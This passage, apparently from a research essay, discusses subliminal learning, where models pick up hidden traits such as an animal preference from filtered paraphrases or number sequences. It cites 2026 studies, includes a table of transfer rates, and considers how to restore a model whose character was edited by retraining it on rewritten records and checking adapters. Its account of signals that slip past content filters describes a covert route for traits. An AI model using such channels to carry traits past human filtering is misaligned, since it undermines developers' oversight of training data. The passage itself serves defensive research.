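Filtering removes open signs of the edited character, such as praise for a bad poem, but it doesn't reliably remove hidden ones. Gisler and colleagues used a model that favoured dolphins to paraphrase sentences about other subjects. They kept only paraphrases that another model rated as almost perfectly faithful, and discarded any that contained words related to dolphins. A copy trained on the remaining paraphrases still named dolphins as its favourite 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The difference was 18 points when every original sentence insulted dolphins. The effect varied between animals, at 11 points for eagles and 2 to 4 for wolves, elephants and owls.

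So the edited model shouldn't clean up its own records. A model from a different family would be safer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models through number sequences. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between small models with different starting weights, but it was usually weak. The table covers only copies whose preference rose above that of every control model.

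| What teacher and copy had in common | Share of copies affected | Typical rise in the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |

A few copies in the last row changed much more, by up to 61 points. Tang and colleagues also found that the frequency of each number can carry the signal. In one family of models, artificial sequences that kept only these frequencies still produced 40–92% of the transfer. A light rewrite that kept most of the edited model's words might therefore keep much of the signal.

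The old checkpoint may be the best model to restate the facts from the transcripts, because training on its own way of writing should pull it towards the character it already has. Shi and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the original model rewrote the answers before the fine-tune. Scores on general tests fell by an average of 11.5 points instead of 28.1, though the models gained slightly less knowledge, 12.7 points instead of 15.2. Combining this with replay might do better still. However, none of these experiments tested whether a rewrite by the old checkpoint, or by an unrelated model, removes a trait from text that an edited model wrote.

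A faithful paraphrase of the fine-tuned model's records will repeat its mistakes. If the model wrongly recorded that a friend's novel was brilliant, the paraphrase will say so too. Wherever possible, the developer should therefore teach the restored model from original sources, such as the novel, the tax code and what other people said, and leave out the fine-tuned model's opinions of them. This works for facts and many skills but works badly for episodes, because much of what there is to remember is what the fine-tuned model said and thought at the time.

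After the retraining, the developer can compare the network's dispositions with those of the old checkpoint. They may also be able to inspect the weight change directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a model's subliminally learned traits from its adapter alone. If the developer stores the re-taught knowledge in an adapter and finds the edited character in it, they can detach the adapter and try again with cleaner records.
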